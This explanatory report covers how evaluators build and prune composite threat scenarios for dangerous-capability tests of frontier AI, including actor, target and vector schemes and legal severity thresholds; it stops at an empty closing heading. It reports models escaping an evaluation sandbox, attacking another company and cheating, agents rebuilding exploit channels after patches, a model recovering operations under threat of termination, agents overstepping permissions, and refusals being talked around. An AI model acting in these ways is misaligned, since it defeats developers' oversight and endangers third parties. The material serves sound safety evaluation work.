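# Designing composite threat scenarios for dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models

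## What is a composite threat scenario, and why test a model against one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help someone else do it. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) run such tests before release, and government institutes and independent evaluators run their own. Many of these tests cover one skill at a time, such as answering virology questions or finding a software flaw. A composite threat scenario is broader and describes a path to harm that requires two or more threat factors to be present at the same time. A threat factor is one condition on that path, such as an actor, a motive, a model capability, a target or a weak safeguard.

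Suppose a moderately skilled criminal group wants money and has access to a tool-using model, one that can run commands on a computer, read the output and choose what to try next. With the model's help, the group carries out a ransomware attack on a regional hospital system, breaking into its network, encrypting its files and demanding payment to restore them.

The scenario combines five factors, none of them severe alone. The actor and the motive are common. Many people with some technical skill want money dishonestly, and most of them never do anything as harmful as shutting down a hospital. Companies sell the capability to programmers. The target is fragile, but its fragility hurts nobody until someone exploits it. Jon Pisani, a cybersecurity consultant quoted in Shaw Local's *Hospital cyberattacks grow more sophisticated as AI lowers barriers* (2026), says that a small business may run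 one or two hosted applications and survive a few days without them, whereas most American hospitals run dozens of interrelated ones and can't stop operating. The last factor is that the group can talk its way around the model's refusal. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, acknowledges that such safeguards are often brittle, but a brittle refusal does no damage if the model couldn't have helped anyway.

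Something close to this happened in September 2026, when attackers encrypted 37 machines at a group of UK schools. The security firm Bitdefender concluded that a person had set the goals while an AI model handled the mechanical work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*. Bitdefender inferred the model's role from the rhythm of the attackers' activity, so this division of labour is probable but unconfirmed.

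The published scenarios closest to the hospital scenario come from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of attack. In two of them, a ransomware group attacks a small or a large enterprise in a class of targets that includes healthcare. The group is in the middle of a five-step scale of operational capacity that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. For simplicity, the paper measures harm in dollars, so a cancelled surgery counts only as a financial cost.

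### From threat model to decision

A scenario is one concrete instance of a threat model, which is a general account of who could cause which harm and how. For the hospital case, the threat model might be "criminals use AI agents to extort money from services that cannot stop working". An evaluation then tests some or all of the scenario on an actual AI model, and the results help decide whether to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or hold it back.

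This is roughly how the large developers describe their own practice. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that its members first pick broad domains of risk, then work with domain experts to build detailed scenarios from historical data and projections of what models will be able to do. The scenarios shape the evaluations, but each company makes its decision through its safety framework, which names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards.

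European rules follow the same order. Providers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Its signatories commit to identifying systemic risks, developing scenarios for each one, evaluating the model, estimating the risk and deciding whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add mitigations and repeat the process. The Code specifies only that the number and detail of the scenarios be "appropriate", which leaves most of the design to the provider. It also calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what that is.

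### Capability, propensity, uplift and baseline risk

Capability is what a model can do, such as finding its way through the network in the hospital scenario. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for scoring dangerous capabilities, treats capability as potential for harm, because actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and which filters catch its output. Propensity is how often a model does something harmful when it could, such as going along with the request in the hospital scenario.

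Uplift is the improvement in an actor's success, speed or reach that comes from using the model rather than existing tools. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the direct way to measure it, which is to give one group of participants the model, withhold it from a control group and compare their results. Murray and colleagues distinguish efficacy uplift (an attack is more likely to work), volume uplift (the group can launch more attacks) and target uplift (the group can take on a larger, better-defended victim). A gang that used to extort dental practices and now tries to extort a hospital network has gained target uplift.

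Baseline risk is the risk from the same scenario when nobody uses AI, and uplift is measured against it. For hospitals, the baseline is not zero. Fox News' *Hospital cyberattacks threaten patient safety* reports that after a ransomware attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center, clinics across the state closed and elective procedures stopped, though emergency care continued. The threat-intelligence firm Cyble counted 168 confirmed healthcare victims of one ransomware group, Qilin, through June, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Qilin ransomware racks up 168 healthcare victims*. So a test in which the model completes the hospital attack does not by itself show that the model adds risk, because the attackers might have succeeded without it.

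The Qilin count is not a clean baseline either, because attackers on hospitals already use AI to write phishing emails and scan networks. Jackson and colleagues expect records of attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers use it more and in ways that are hard to detect. Studies with recruited participants may then be the only way to estimate uplift. Murray and colleagues worked around the problem by relying mostly on statistics from before attackers widely used AI, but those statistics will become less useful as they age.

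### Misuse, and harm by the model itself

The hospital scenario involves a person who wants to cause harm and a model that supplies some of the means, but in other composite scenarios no person wants the harm. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno discusses the case as an early example of strong capability and loss of control amplifying each other.

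It was also a composite, because the models could exploit software flaws, had something to gain from cheating, and were not fully isolated. There had also been warnings. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure weeks earlier to coordinate exploits and cheat; OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their channel for coordinating.

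The hospital example can easily be changed from a misuse scenario into a loss-of-control scenario. In the new version, a contractor runs the same tool-using model as a maintenance agent on the hospital's network. The model has broad permissions and a task it cannot finish by permitted means, and nobody reads the logs. The capability and target are the same, but there are no criminals, and the model's propensity replaces their motive. The EU Code covers both kinds of scenario. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the risks that providers must always assess include cyber offence and loss of control.

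To find out what a determined criminal could get from a model, evaluators often test a version with its refusals reduced, since real attackers can often get past them. For the maintenance agent, they need to test the version people will deploy, because the question is what the model does unprompted.

### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum sorts current practice into relative capability, bottleneck and threat simulation assessments. They differ mainly in how much of a scenario they test.

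A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that evaluators have already judged. If the new model is broadly weaker than a model that was safe enough without safeguards, it presents acceptable risk. A model about as strong as one that particular safeguards made safe also presents acceptable risk, provided that the developer applies those safeguards again. The comparison relies mostly on automated benchmarks, so it takes only days. A model that trails its predecessor on every cyber benchmark probably doesn't need to be tested against a hospital scenario. But evaluators cannot use the comparison to clear a model that is well ahead of all earlier ones, and they can miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, in a model whose ordinary scores look unremarkable.

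A bottleneck assessment begins with experts judging which step most limits success. For example, they may judge that groups like this one often get a foothold in a hospital but seldom gain control of the wider network. If the model can't help with that step, the barrier would remain even if everyone had the model. The main weakness of this method is its reliance on the experts' judgement, because a model may fail at the step they chose and still help with another. Tools released after the test may also change the result, and two models that each fail alone may succeed together, with one supplying the ideas and the other the implementation.

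A threat simulation assessment runs a large part of the scenario from start to finish with safe substitutes for the harmful parts, such as an imitation hospital network with invented patient records. It doesn't depend on anyone having picked the right bottleneck, and the forum calls it the most direct measure of risk widely available. However, a failure may come from a poor design or too few trials rather than a weak model. A success can overstate what an attacker could do, because the organisers remove some real obstacles by setting a clear goal and providing the equipment. Simulations are also expensive enough that the forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the overall situation, rather than for every release.

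The forum's rough sequence follows from these strengths. It starts with comparison, turns to bottlenecks if comparison is inconclusive, and uses simulation if no bottleneck remains. In practice, the last two overlap. None of the three methods can rule out a scenario that nobody thought to include.

### Why single-skill scores mislead

The main argument for composite scenarios is that factors interact. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the risk from one capability may be below the level of concern alone but may rise above it when combined with another capability or affordance (something the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as using a tool). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that several moderate abilities can support effective action in a suitable workflow.

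Suppose a model is passable at writing emails and at making sense of an unfamiliar network, and can keep retrying indefinitely. A group that uses it for all of this, with a person stepping in whenever it gets stuck, may get much further than most people would expect from its reassuring scores on separate tests.

Jackson and colleagues warn that tests of isolated capabilities can overestimate risk as well as underestimate it. NIST notes that harm to the public often requires a whole chain of tasks, and the model helps with only some of them. A high score at finding software flaws might cause alarm about attacks on hospitals even though the group using the model doesn't know how to negotiate or collect a ransom.

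It is much less clear how often interactions change the verdict. The argument comes from how attacks work, and nobody seems to have measured a rate. SaferAI's nine cyber models offer some support, since no single factor (number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success, damage per attack) accounts for most of the uplift across the scenarios. But those results rest on estimates by experts and by language models used in place of experts, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The single-skill test also has advantages. It takes few resources to repeat, its failures are easy to trace, and its score is relevant to many possible attacks, while a composite test covers one path and its close variants.

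### The same model in different hands

A model has no single level of danger, because the danger depends partly on who is using it. CSIS describes this in terms of a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach the gate, including expertise, money, infrastructure, access and staff. Every actor already has some rungs, and AI adds others. The danger depends on how many rungs are still missing after that.

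A bored teenager, the criminal group and a state intelligence service might all use the same model against the hospital network. The teenager gains several rungs but may still have no way to profit from the intrusion or evade the police. The state could probably have carried out the attack already, so the model mainly adds speed or concealment. The criminal group may be one or two rungs short, so the model could make the attack feasible. According to the CSIS account, a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, which depends on the actor facing that constraint.

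This picture treats a gate as either within reach or not, while real attacks succeed with some probability. It also leaves out motive, since the state may be able to reach the gate but not want to. The picture is most useful as a reminder to specify the actor before interpreting the score.

The height of a gate represents difficulty, and CSIS states explicitly that it does not represent how bad the outcome would be. Test designers can similarly confuse harm severity with test stringency. Harm severity is how bad the outcome would be if the scenario succeeded, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit. Test stringency is how demanding the test conditions are, based on the skill, tools, time, access and pressure that the evaluator sets. A very demanding test can concern a fairly minor harm.

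A scenario is plausible if its factors could occur together in the world, as those of the hospital scenario clearly could. Test realism is whether the test looks like real use to the model. An imitation hospital with four employees, no email traffic and a single suspiciously labelled file would lack test realism even if the plot were plausible.

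## How do evaluators choose which threat factors to combine?

The hospital scenario is one of many possible combinations. Replacing the criminal group with a hobbyist or a foreign intelligence service, the hospital with a bank or a water utility, or the ransomware with phishing or data theft creates another scenario to test. The number of combinations is the product of the number of options for each factor, so each added factor multiplies the total. Because simulating even one attack from start to finish is expensive, evaluators need rules for which factors to vary and which combinations to keep, and published schemes differ on both.

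### Crossing actors, targets and attack types

SaferAI's method starts with a domain of risk, such as cyber offence, and a type of harm to count. Murray and colleagues then divide the domain by actor, target and vector. The actor turns a hazard into a harmful event, the target suffers the harm, and the vector is the type of attack. They prefer to take the categories for each factor from an established list, so that another team can repeat the exercise. For cyber offence, the actors come from a five-step scale of operational capacity published by RAND, a US research organisation. The targets come from the critical infrastructure sectors that US and British agencies list, including healthcare, finance and defence. The vectors come from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which has seven categories, including phishing, malware and denial of service (flooding a system with traffic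 until it fails).

Crossing the lists gives 560 combinations. The paper doesn't break that figure down, but it equals five actor levels times seven vectors times the 16 sectors on the US list.

The team then cuts the list in two passes. In the first, it keeps combinations that are common in historical data, plus a few novel elements for variety, and removes combinations that look unrealistic, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. In the second, it makes sure the remaining set covers the ways AI helps attackers. It looks for scenarios where a particular model capability would raise the risk most, scenarios where AI lets attackers do far more of something they already do (throughput), and scenarios that were impossible before (novelty). Its example of novelty is an attacker who overcomes previously sufficient defences at a bank or an electrical grid by greatly increasing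 the pace and breadth of the attack.

Murray and colleagues used slightly different rules when they applied the method to cyber offence in the companion report. They favoured historically prevalent scenarios, removed unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those in which they expected AI to provide more than negligible uplift. Unlike the rules in the method paper, these do not include novelty, and they require uplift instead of treating it as a reason to include a scenario.

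The team refined the nine remaining scenarios over several rounds with four cybersecurity experts. Hobbyists carry out one of them, a phishing fraud. Second-level attackers steal data in one scenario and break in to obtain access for other criminals in another. Third-level groups carry out a denial-of-service attack and two ransomware attacks, one on a small enterprise and one on a large enterprise. Fourth-level attackers sabotage a small infrastructure facility in one scenario and a large one in another, and the most capable states conduct espionage.

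Before filtering, SaferAI merged the sectors into four groups of targets. It also replaced most of the seven vectors with fuller descriptions of attacks, because a category such as phishing covers only one step. Its nine scenarios therefore cannot be counted as a share of the 560 original combinations. A fairer count pairs the five actor levels with the four target groups, which gives 20 pairs, and the nine scenarios use five of them. Actors at the three lowest levels attack only the "financially attractive and data-rich" group, which includes healthcare. Those at the fourth level attack only infrastructure that depends on industrial control systems, and those at the fifth attack only targets of interest to states. No scenario covers the remaining group, transport and emergency services.

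So each actor level is paired with exactly one kind of target. If AI helped fourth-level attackers more than third-level ones, evaluators could not tell from the nine scenarios whether the difference came from the attackers' skill or the change of target.

### Combining environment, source and capability

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, combine a different set of factors in their scheme: the deployment environment (where and under what conditions the model operates), the threat source (where the danger comes from) and the enabling capability (what the model can do that makes the harm possible).

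Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses these combinations to guide decisions about development and deployment. Analysts work out how a particular environment, source and capability could together produce a threat. They then identify unacceptable outcomes, which become red lines, and concrete scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes, which become yellow lines and act as early warnings. A model that crosses neither line is in the green zone and suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has adequately reduced the risk.

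The laboratory used the scheme to choose seven risk areas, ranging from cyber offence to self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines without human supervision. It then placed models in zones for six of them. Evaluators can use a line only if the scenario behind it is specific enough to compare with a test result. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line, and it said that a firmer claim would need more detailed threat modelling. It gave no zone for the seventh area, collusion between AI agents, because collusion is a property of a whole system and cannot be assessed from one model's capability.

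The February 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed the tests but not the selection scheme. Its change log lists no new factors, and it still cites the July 2025 framework. It updated five of the seven areas, leaving collusion and the combined biology and chemistry area unchanged. The largest change was in cyber offence, where 17 new scenarios brought the total to 32 environments. Some mix vulnerable computers with harmless ones, some require the model to break into one machine to reach the next, and some put a working firewall in front of the target. The new version also added a self-replication scenario, in which an agent has to keep a service running while facing termination, and tests of how agents change as they accumulate memories and tools. The laboratory also tried out mitigations for several areas.

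Most of these additions vary the environment around a capability that the laboratory was already testing. This is a sensible use of the scheme, since a model that can break into one undefended machine may fail in a network of twenty. But the additions only test areas the analysts had already chosen in more depth.

### The hospital under both schemes

The original hospital scenario fits both schemes. In SaferAI's terms, a third-level group attacks a healthcare target with ransomware, and the large-enterprise version covers a regional hospital system. In the Shanghai scheme, the threat source is the criminal group, the enabling capability is the model's skill with tools and networks, and the environment is wherever the group runs the model. An assessor might set the red line at a shutdown of hospital care across a region, and the yellow line at a model that can help an intruder with access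 to one infected computer take control of a simulated hospital network.

The schemes come apart when one detail of the scenario changes.

| Change to the hospital scenario | Crossing actor, target and vector | Combining environment, source and capability |
|---|---|---|
| The group attacks a small clinic instead | A different scenario, because victim size matters | The same combination, unless the assessor adds the victim |
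| The group runs an open model on its own computers, out of the provider's sight | The same scenario | A new environment, so a new scenario |
| A hobbyist replaces the group | A different actor, for whom the only surviving scenario is phishing | A new source, if the assessor separates sources by skill |
| A maintenance agent damages the network with no criminal involved | No place on the actor scale | A new source, so a new scenario |

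The second row follows from Murray and colleagues' assumption that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities, whether they modify an open model or get past a closed model's safeguards. This fixes the safeguard factor at its worst value, so evaluators cannot use these scenarios to measure how much a particular safeguard helps. Under the Shanghai scheme, they can treat a monitored service and an unmonitored copy as separate cases.

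The last row matters most for a suite that is supposed to cover harm by the model itself. SaferAI intends its method to extend to loss of control, and an assessor could write "the model" in the actor column, but the scale behind that column ranks human operations and does not include the maintenance agent. The Shanghai scheme already has room for this case. The tradeoff is that it has no separate factor for the victim, so it does not prompt the assessor to consider whether a hospital is a worse target than a dental practice.

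SaferAI's grouping also hides differences within a group. It puts healthcare with banks, shops and technology firms because they have similar attack surfaces, attract attackers for similar reasons and suffer similar disruption. That is reasonable for attacks meant to steal records or money. But hospitals cannot stop operating, and in that respect they are more like the emergency services, which are in the group that has no scenario. An attack that diverts ambulances across a region would have to be classified as an ordinary large-enterprise ransomware case.

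### Starting from the system instead of the attack

Both schemes work best when the assessor already knows what an attack looks like. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) criticise evaluations that rely on a limited set of predetermined harm scenarios, comparing them to surface excavations that cannot reveal what lies deeper. They propose indexing hazards by the characteristics of the AI system and the parts of the world it affects instead.

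The index has four broad categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is what it knows, for instance about software vulnerabilities or human psychology. Affordances are the inputs, configurations and surroundings that let it act. Impact domains are where the harm falls, whether on individuals, society or the biosphere. Below the categories are four finer levels: groups, individual aspects, clusters of related hazards and single hazards. The index is meant to cover the upper three levels broadly. The clusters and single hazards are only illustrations, and assessors are expected to add hazards that suit the system they are assessing.

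Assessors can still fill in the lower levels using catalogues of known attacks. For example, the paper takes phishing from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, adapts it into AI-written messages tailored to a particular victim, and files the result under knowledge of psychology. Because assessors add known attacks late, as examples to place in the index, they still have to look at the parts of the index that have no such example.

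Assessors then take each aspect in turn, raise it to the highest level plausible for this system while holding the others fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. The paper calls this bottleneck analysis, but "bottleneck" here means the aspect under examination, not necessarily the step that limits an attacker most. In two further analyses, assessors look for aspects that amplify each other, and separate harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people don't want, from harm from incompetence, where it fails at something they do want.

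Applying the last distinction to the hospital produces a scenario that an assessor who started from ransomware would probably never consider. Suppose the maintenance agent is excellent at writing and running scripts but poor at recognising what a system is for. Told to free up storage, it quickly deletes the only recent backup of the patient records from every server. There was no attacker, and the model had no aim of its own. It caused the damage because it didn't recognise what the backup was for, and its skill with scripts let the damage spread. An assessor who started from the affordance "can delete files on any server" would have been unlikely to miss this scenario.

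Murray and colleagues call the result systematic but say that it leaves a "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues partly agree, saying that an assessment can go deep on a few threats or broad across many, but rarely both. They choose breadth because they think a mediocre answer to the right question is worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is a good argument for deciding where to look, but a weaker one for building a test, which needs a particular hospital, task and definition of success. Users of the index still have to make a selection, but they do it later, when they sample the hazards and prioritise those they judge most consequential.

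### What the pruning rules remove

Filtering for historical prevalence favours attacks that people could already carry out without AI, because those attacks dominate the records. Such attacks, including the hospital scenario, are worth testing. But criminals had less need of AI for attacks they often carried out successfully without it, and the harms that depend most on AI have little or no historical record. Before July 2026, an evaluator using this filter would have had little reason to keep a scenario in which models under test break out and attack another company.

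This objection applies only partly to SaferAI's vectors, because they came from a study of attempts to use AI. But the records have other faults. Jackson and colleagues report concerns about what organisations choose to disclose, and add that many entries record an incident but not the tools the attackers used. Systems for tracking software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's contribution even where other sources confirm it, so an attack in which AI mattered can be recorded as one in which it did not.

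The plausibility filter can also remove a combination because the attackers lack a skill that the model might supply. SaferAI gives two versions of the same example. According to the method paper, hobbyists "typically" will not attack well-guarded defence targets, which is mostly a claim about behaviour and might stay true however good the models get. According to the cyber report, hobbyists are generally not *able* to attack critical infrastructure, but the evaluation is supposed to investigate whether a model would make them able.

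The team anticipated some of this. It paired the two ransomware scenarios, and the two infrastructure scenarios, to look for target uplift. But within each pair, the actor is the same and the victims belong to the same group. No scenario has a hobbyist or an ordinary criminal group reaching infrastructure they couldn't reach before, which is the form of target uplift that would surprise people most.

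An evaluator could narrow the set of combinations by asking why a combination looks implausible. If the actor has no conceivable motive, or the parts contradict one another, better models will not make the combination plausible, and the evaluator can drop it. If the actor lacks only skill, patience or staff, the combination's plausibility depends on whether the model can make up for what is missing, so it is a candidate for testing. This would leave more scenarios than SaferAI kept, though far fewer than 560.

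Only the expected-uplift rule has had anything like a check. The team admitted only scenarios in which it expected AI to help, then estimated the risk in each. At the AI capabilities of the time, the estimates showed uplift in seven of the nine. The other two may show uplift as models improve, but the team's expectation was at least premature for them. This check can't detect the opposite error, because a scenario in which the team wrongly expects AI *not* to help is excluded before anyone analyses it.

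Expert review does not clearly correct for any of this. The four experts who refined SaferAI's list had complementary backgrounds, but all worked in cybersecurity. A hospital emergency planner might have objected to dropping the emergency services, and an insurer might have merged scenarios that a network specialist would separate. Jackson and colleagues note that few people understand both the domain and AI, and that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. If so, experts judge what is realistic partly from the same incident records used in the first filter, and their agreement with that filter is only weak evidence that it is right. Nobody seems to have given the same starting list to two separate panels and compared what each kept, though the experiment would be fairly inexpensive.

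### Why evaluators prune anyway

Without pruning, there would be too many combinations to test. SaferAI originally considered two further factors, the attacker's intent and the target's level of defence. It left them out because it judged that intent follows from the actor and vector, and defence level from the target. The second assumption is only roughly true of hospitals, which vary a great deal in how well they defend themselves, but including both factors, with just three values each, would have increased the number of combinations from 560 to 5,040.

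Even nine scenarios strained the available people. An expert reviewed each baseline model, but the full panel of nine human experts estimated uplift for only one scenario, and the team used language models to estimate it for the rest. A suite of 560 threat simulations, each with its own imitation network and repeated trials, is not feasible for a release decision.

Testing fewer than all combinations shrinks the suite only a little. An evaluator who just wants each sector to appear with each vector at least once, regardless of the actor, still needs at least 112 scenarios, because 16 sectors and 7 vectors make 112 pairs and each scenario covers one pair.

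Leaving out many of the missing combinations also loses little. A large share of the 560 would be near-copies, such as the same malware attack on two similar sectors, and others would pair an actor with an attack it has no use for. An evaluator will probably learn more from a careful study of one hospital attack than from a shallow test of forty variants. These are strong reasons to choose only a few scenarios, but they don't particularly support choosing them by prevalence.

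### Coverage, and what a clean result says about the rest

Coverage is the share of possible combinations that a test suite samples. It depends heavily on how the evaluator lists those combinations, as the difference between nine in 560 and five in 20 shows. Splitting healthcare into hospitals, clinics and laboratories would lower the coverage of an unchanged suite, and merging sectors would raise it.

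A plain count also treats every combination as equally important. What a decision-maker would like to know is how much of the total *risk* the tested scenarios carry. If $r_i$ is the risk from combination $i$, this is

$$\text{risk-weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{tested}} r_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{all}} r_i}.$$

Nine well-chosen scenarios might score 80 per cent or 5 per cent on this measure. Nobody can calculate the score, because the denominator includes the risk from every unanalysed combination. Evaluators use prevalence and expert judgement instead, which have the faults just described.

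Suppose an evaluator tests nine of the 560 combinations, chosen at random, and finds that the model adds no serious danger in any of them. If a fraction $p$ of all the combinations were dangerous, the chance of drawing none of them would be about $(1-p)^9$, which falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.28. Even if the tests never err, the result is therefore compatible with more than 150 dangerous combinations at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out more than 5 per cent of the combinations being dangerous, the evaluator would have to test nearly 60 and find no serious danger in any of them.

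Evaluators don't pick the scenarios in real suites at random, which can make a clean result stronger or weaker evidence. It is stronger if they chose the worst cases. If a skilled group with full access to the model can't breach a poorly defended hospital network, a less skilled group with the same model is unlikely to breach a well-defended one. One clean test can therefore cover many scenarios that are easier to resist, which is the best argument for a small suite.

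The argument holds for whether an attack succeeds but not for uplift, because the strongest actors may need the model least. Finding no concerning uplift for a strong actor is therefore weak evidence about uplift for a weak one. The estimates by Murray and colleagues show no consistent tendency for AI to help either low-level or high-level attackers more, so an evaluator cannot treat either end of the scale as the worst case. The argument also fails for factors with no natural order of difficulty, such as the type of attack (ransomware or phishing) or the type of actor (a criminal or a misbehaving maintenance agent).

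Adding a single threat factor can sharply change a model's results. In the self-replication tests that Liu and colleagues report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had an "operation recovery" rate of 0 per cent before the testers added a strong threat of termination and 70 per cent afterwards. A test suite without the threat would have missed this behaviour. This result comes from one model in one artificial setting, so it cannot show how common such jumps are, but evaluators cannot assume that similar combinations of factors will produce similar results.

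Jackson and colleagues, who include designers of both SaferAI's method and the hazard index, acknowledge that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, and that no objective criteria exist for a "sufficient" set of scenarios. How much this matters depends on how the results are used. One scenario in which the model makes a hospital attack feasible is enough to justify a safeguard, regardless of the other combinations. A lower bound is also enough to compare two safeguards against the same attack. But it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe to release, because that claim also covers the combinations evaluators left out.

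For that purpose, an evaluator would need to publish the discarded combinations and the reason for discarding each one. Some of those reasons go out of date. "Hobbyists cannot attack critical infrastructure" may have been a sound reason to drop a scenario when the team drew up its list, but the team needs to recheck it with every more capable model. A reader who sees only the nine scenarios the team kept cannot know that the suite depends on that assumption.

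## How is severity set when nothing comparable has happened?

A threat simulation on an imitation hospital network can show how often a model takes control of the network. Nobody in the imitation hospital gets hurt, so the test can't show how many patients would die if criminals did the same to a real regional hospital system. That figure, the scenario's harm severity, has to come mostly from outside the test.

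Some scenarios have a record to start from. Criminals already attack hospitals, but emergency care continued during the attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center, so that case is poor evidence about an attack that stops such care. Others have hardly any record. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard paper on AI-enabled terrorism, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that biological and chemical incidents are harder to judge, partly because no major ones have happened so far.

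When no comparable event has happened, evaluators set severity by taking a numerical threshold from law or a developer's policy, sorting harms into broad bands, asking experts, or extrapolating from smaller events.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The most precise severity thresholds are in American state law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

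New York's RAISE Act originally set a different threshold from California's, over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators then passed an amending bill, S8828, which brought the act closer to California's law. The bill text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms the figures. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the statute page, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

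California's threshold also changed, from more than 100 people in a State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft to more than 50 in a later Assembly analysis. None of the statute's sixteen legislative findings gives a reason for choosing 50.

An evaluator who borrows this threshold for the hospital scenario has to apply it to the damage from each incident, not the yearly total. Suppose criminals carry out thirty attacks a year that each destroy $40 million of property. The yearly total is $1.2 billion, but no single attack comes near the threshold. One $1.5 billion attack every fifty years crosses it, even though the average is only $30 million a year. SaferAI's cyber models estimate expected damage per year, so comparing their results with the legal threshold requires first working out how large individual attacks get. SB 53 also doesn't define "single incident". If a group uses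 one software flaw to hit thirty hospitals in a weekend, lawyers could argue that this is one incident or thirty.

The definition also restricts how the harm comes about. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the original hospital scenario, a criminal group runs the model and steps in when it gets stuck, so on a plain reading the attack doesn't count, no matter how many patients die. If the operators left the model alone, the same attack would count at 51 casualties. Human involvement doesn't rule out cases where a model gives someone expert-level assistance in creating a chemical or biological weapon.

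The third route is that the model evades the control of its developer or user. The maintenance agent from the loss-of-control version would fit if it worked around its permissions. The agent that deleted the backups by mistake may not fit any of the three routes. It might still trigger a report, because developers must tell the state about any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, even if only one patient is injured. The same statute therefore contains two severity thresholds for different purposes.

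The statute counts a serious injury the same as a death. Casualties and property damage have separate thresholds and aren't added together, so an attack that seriously injures 45 patients and destroys $900 million of property meets neither. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count. It is less clear whether a hospital's lost income from cancelled operations does, since the statute covers damage to or loss of property, whereas the earlier draft covered damage to "rights in money or property".

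### Developers' own definitions

Developers' policies have often been vaguer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how members add safeguards when a model could otherwise enable "serious harm", and says thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be hard to set. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to "significant or severe harm" from misaligned models. Jackson and colleagues find that most such thresholds are qualitative or describe a capability, and they cite "meaningful uplift" as a phrase that identifies the right concern but is too loose to enforce consistently.

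Some developers have published figures for how much harm they consider catastrophic or severe. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI used similar magnitudes for "severe harm" in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Outside the companies, Karnofsky (2024) looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in total damage to society, or a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Of these three standards, only Karnofsky's sets a lower probability threshold for greater harm.

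| Line | People | Money | Required link to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | The model materially contributes |
| Anthropic's policy, version 1.0 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | The model directly causes it, and it wouldn't have happened otherwise |
| Karnofsky's criteria | None given | $10 billion or $100 billion, depending on likelihood | The model adds to the risks society already faces |

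The dollar figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and part of that gap comes from what each threshold triggers, not from disagreement about what a catastrophe is. Under SB 53, a developer has to write a framework, publish summaries of its assessments and report incidents, and the penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. Karnofsky's tripwires are meant to trigger safeguards that may be difficult and expensive, and possibly a delay in releasing the model. It makes sense to require paperwork at a lower level of harm than would justify delaying a release. That reasoning is lost if an evaluator takes the figure from one setting and uses it in the other.

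### How a tenfold assumption changes the verdict

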